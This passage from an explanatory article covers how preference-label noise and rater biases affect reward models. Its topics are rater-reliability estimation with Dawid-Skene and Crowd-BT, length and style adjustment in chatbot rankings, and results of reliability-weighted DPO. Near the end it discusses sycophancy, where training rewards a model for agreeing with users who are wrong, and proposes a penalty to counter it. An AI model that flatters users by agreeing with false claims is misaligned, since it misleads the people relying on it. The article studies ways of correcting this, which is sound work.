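This method could help when a label is a mistake, but a sincere, unusual preference also resembles a mistake when compared with what the model has learned most people prefer. Because the method relies partly on the model's own scores to identify unreliable labels, it may reinforce preferences the model has already learned.

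Xu and colleagues' method also can't represent a habit of choosing the longer answer. It uses the size of the length difference but not which answer is longer, so the estimated flip rate is the same whether the long or the short answer won. Errors can be more common on some pairs than on others, but within each pair they remain symmetric.

### Estimating each rater's reliability

A developer can also let the flip rate vary between raters. The standard method comes from Dawid and Skene, who showed in 1979 how to estimate people's error rates without knowing the right answers. The method starts with the majority label for each item and measures how often each rater matches it. It then recalculates the likely answers, giving more weight to raters who matched more often, and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing.

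Suppose one rater is right 90% of the time and two others are right 60% of the time. The first chooses A and the others choose B. If A and B were equally likely beforehand, the odds in favour of A are (0.9/0.1) × (0.4/0.6)², or 4 to 1. Under the model, A therefore has an 80% chance of being right, even though two of the three raters chose B.

The accuracies come from the pattern of agreement. If two raters with accuracies a and b make independent errors on two equally common answers, they agree when both are right or both are wrong:

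agreement = ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)

2 × agreement − 1 = (2a − 1)(2b − 1)

In the example, the good rater agrees with each of the others on 58% of items, and the other two agree with each other on 52%. The left-hand side of the second line is then 0.16, 0.16 and 0.04 for the three pairs of raters. Multiplying the first two and dividing by the third gives (2a − 1)² = 0.64 for the good rater, so a is 0.9. The method doesn't require known correct answers, but it does assume that most raters do better than chance.

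The full model estimates how often each rater gives each label for each correct label, instead of a single accuracy per rater, so it can learn that someone says "tie" too often or favours the left-hand answer. It cannot detect a preference for longer answers if the labels are just "A" and "B", because the longer answer is sometimes A and sometimes B. A developer could make an individual rater's length preference visible by recoding the labels as "longer" and "shorter".

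Crowd-BT, published in 2013, combines reliability estimates with the Bradley–Terry formula. If P is the usual probability that A beats B, a rater with reliability β chooses A with probability:

β × P + (1 − β) × (1 − P)

At β = 1 the rater follows the formula, at 0.5 they choose at random, and at 0 they always reverse their choice. This is the random-flip model again, with a separate e = 1 − β for each rater.

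*Finding the Signal in the Spam* (Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) instead multiplies the score gap by the rater's reliability. The two models treat easy pairs differently. A Crowd-BT rater with β = 0.8 picks the better answer 77% of the time when the score gap is 3, and never more than 80% however large the gap. Under the multiplied model, a rater with reliability 0.4 also picks the better answer 77% of the time at a gap of 3, but reaches 92% at a gap of 6. Crowd-BT therefore suits raters who sometimes click without reading, while the multiplied model suits raters who struggle only with close calls.

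### When most raters share a bias

These models identify good raters by their agreement with others, which fails if the others share a habit. Suppose a careful rater is right 90% of the time, and two others always choose the longer answer without reading either one. The longer answer is better in half the pairs. The two raters who choose by length always agree with each other, and each agrees with the careful rater half the time. The formula above then gives them an accuracy of 100% and the careful rater 50%, so the model would give no weight to the careful rater's labels.

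Biased raters can distort the estimates even when they are a minority. Suppose four raters out of ten always choose the longer answer and the other six are each 70% accurate. Any two of the six agree on only 58% of pairs. The model fits the labels better if it treats the four as perfect and the six as guessing than if it treats the six as judging quality. Most raters' habits are less rigid, but they still push the estimates in the same direction.

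Shared working conditions could create such a bias. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk point out that if strain shifts many raters' judgements the same way, quality control based on agreement will not remove the shift. It would make the raters who resisted the shift look unreliable.

Hidden items in which the shorter answer is right can also help here. If the developer enters those answers in the model as known, raters who always choose the longer answer will get lower reliability estimates. Crowd-BT originally used items with known answers to set its starting estimates. Shejole and colleagues present not needing such items as an advantage, since they can be expensive or unavailable, but without them the model cannot distinguish a shared bias from the truth.

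### Tests on human comparisons

Shejole and colleagues tested reliability models on two sets of human comparisons with known answers. In one, people judged which of two faces was older, and in the other, which of two passages was harder to read. The table shows how often each method put two items in the right order.

| Method | Faces | Passages |
|---|---|---|
| Plain Bradley–Terry | 79.0% | 68.0% |
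| Crowd-BT | 79.2% | 70.0% |
| Shejole and colleagues' method | 79.2% | 69.6% |

The gain was tiny for faces and two points at most for passages. One reason may be that the face dataset already excluded workers who failed hidden items with large age differences, which left fewer bad labels to correct.

Reliability models did much better than plain Bradley–Terry only when the researchers added artificial spammers, up to 44% of the workers. Some clicked at random, some always chose the same side, and some deliberately reversed their choices. None shared a habit with the real raters, such as preferring longer answers, so these tests don't show how the models handle errors that raters share, which are the most worrying kind.

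The setting was also easier than working with chatbot data, because each face appeared in about 55 comparisons and each passage in about 50, whereas a chatbot answer often appears in only one. The repeated comparisons provided far more evidence about each item, and therefore about who judged it well.

Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, applied the Dawid–Skene model to chatbot preferences from MultiPref and HelpSteer2, two datasets in which several people judged each pair. They discarded pairs that the model classed as ties and gave more weight to pairs on which reliable raters agreed. With five equally reliable raters, a unanimous pair counted about 1.7 times as much as one split three to two.

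The table shows DPO's results on Arena-Hard, a test in which a language model compares answers to difficult requests with answers from an older version of GPT-4.

| Data and model | Before training | Ordinary DPO | DPO with reliability estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref, Llama 3 8B | 36.9% | 43.7% | 46.6% |
| MultiPref, Qwen2.5 7B | 74.4% | 78.2% | 77.1% |
| HelpSteer2, Llama 3 8B | 36.9% | 35.0% | 36.7% |
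| HelpSteer2, Qwen2.5 7B | 74.4% | 74.8% | 76.9% |

The win rate rose in 32 of 36 comparisons across three training methods and three measures, and 15 of the increases were statistically significant. Most increases were modest, and the largest came with a training method called SimPO. SimPO training on HelpSteer2 had cut Llama's Arena-Hard score from 36.9% to 6.1%. With reliability estimates, the score was 26.1%, still well below the untrained model's.

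These gains may not have come from knowing which raters were reliable. HelpSteer2 does not identify its raters, so Huang and colleagues treated whoever was listed first for each pair as one rater, whoever was listed second as another, and so on. The method helped there too, even though each "rater" may have been several people.

Dropping doubtful pairs may explain part of the improvement. The model classed 29% of MultiPref pairs as ties, compared with 12% under simple averaging. When the researchers instead removed the pairs that raters themselves were least confident about, Llama's Arena-Hard score rose from 43.7% to 45.2%, about half the gain of the full method. A useful control would remove as many pairs as the model did, choosing those with the most evenly split votes. If that worked equally well, developers would not need to estimate reliability.

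### Adjusting for length and formatting

To correct a directional error, a developer needs to measure what raters are favouring. Public chatbot rankings do this by adding style to the Bradley–Terry formula. In log odds, the logarithm of a share divided by the remaining share, the formula becomes:

log odds that A wins = s(A) − s(B) + w × (style difference)

The method estimates the weight w together with the scores, then ranks the chatbots by the scores alone. It can separate w from the scores because the same two chatbots are compared many times, and which one gives the longer answer varies.

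Suppose chatbot A beats chatbot B 65% of the time when A's answer is longer and 45% of the time when it is shorter by the same proportion. The log odds are 0.62 and −0.20. Their average, 0.21, is A's advantage at equal length, which is a 55% win rate. If A writes the longer answer in nine out of ten contests, it wins 63% of them overall, so adjusting for length removes most of its lead.

Arena introduced this method in August 2024. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) describes four style measures: length, headers, bold text and lists. The length measure is the difference between the two answers' lengths divided by their total, so an extra 20 tokens matters more when the answers are short. Length had by far the largest weight, 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists. A style measure's weight can easily include the effect of something correlated with it. When the researchers left length out, for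 example, the weight for lists rose to 0.111, because answers with more lists also tend to be longer.

Grok-2-mini fell from 6th to 18th in the rankings and GPT-4o-mini from 6th to 11th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. The chatbot ranking method in Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* also adjusts for style.

Arena's *Sentiment Control* later adjusted for emojis and tone as well, using a language model to classify each chatbot's tone from very negative to very positive. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time. After the adjustment, Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick fell in the rankings, and the more restrained Claude 3.7 rose. A developer could adjust for confidence in the same way by having a model rate how certain each answer sounds.

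### What the adjustment can remove by mistake

These rankings are based on real votes, but there is no ground truth to show whether the adjusted order is more accurate. LMSYS acknowledges that a longer answer may also be better, for instance because it explains its reasoning step by step. If a model wins more often when it writes more because the extra text is useful, the adjustment unfairly lowers its score, but the votes would look the same if raters simply liked length.

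Tone raises the same difficulty. Very negative answers beat merely negative ones 65% of the time, which Arena attributes to users who ask a chatbot to make fun of them. The negative tone is part of what those users wanted.

The padding test described earlier can help narrow down how much of the length effect to remove. Suppose raters choose the padded version of an answer over the original 52.5% of the time, a shift of 0.10 in log odds. If the padding lengthens answers as much as in the contests above, only 0.10 of the 0.41 length effect reflects a preference for length itself. Removing just that part would lower A's win rate when it writes more from 65% to about 63%, whereas removing the whole effect would lower it to 55%.

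The formula also assumes that style shifts the log odds by the same amount on every pair. That works if all raters lean slightly towards confident answers, but not if some always choose them. In the example that opened this section, 20% of labels went to the confident answer automatically, which moved the log odds by 0.49. If 95% of raters had truly preferred A, the same habit would have moved the log odds by 1.8. A single weight would therefore correct too little on clear pairs or too much on close ones. FactorBT, a 2019 model that Shejole and colleagues included in their tests, fits this situation better because it assumes that raters judge some pairs on quality and others only on irrelevant features such as screen position.

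Sycophancy needs a more targeted correction, because agreeing with a user is only a fault when the user is wrong. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty on agreement that stops training from making it more common. In the earlier example, where raters' preference for agreement raised the score of agreeing answers by 0.5, subtracting 0.5 from those scores would keep the model's rate of agreement at 20% instead of letting it rise to 29%. The penalty does not reduce the mistakes the model was already making, and the developer has to know which prompts contain false claims. The support for the penalty is mainly mathematical, because the experiments focus on whether reward gaps, including those created by biases the researchers injected, predict changes in behaviour. They don't show that the penalty corrects for errors in ordinary human labels.

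Developers can't use ordinary held-out labels to choose between these corrections, because those labels share the same bias. In the opening example, a model that gives A a 48% chance will predict new labels better than one that gives it the true 60%. A fairer test is to train one reward model with the correction and one without, find pairs that the two models rank differently, and ask experts with plenty of time to judge them. If the experts agree with the corrected model on 120 of 200 such pairs, its agreement rate is 60% with a standard error of about 3.5 points, which is good evidence that the correction helped.
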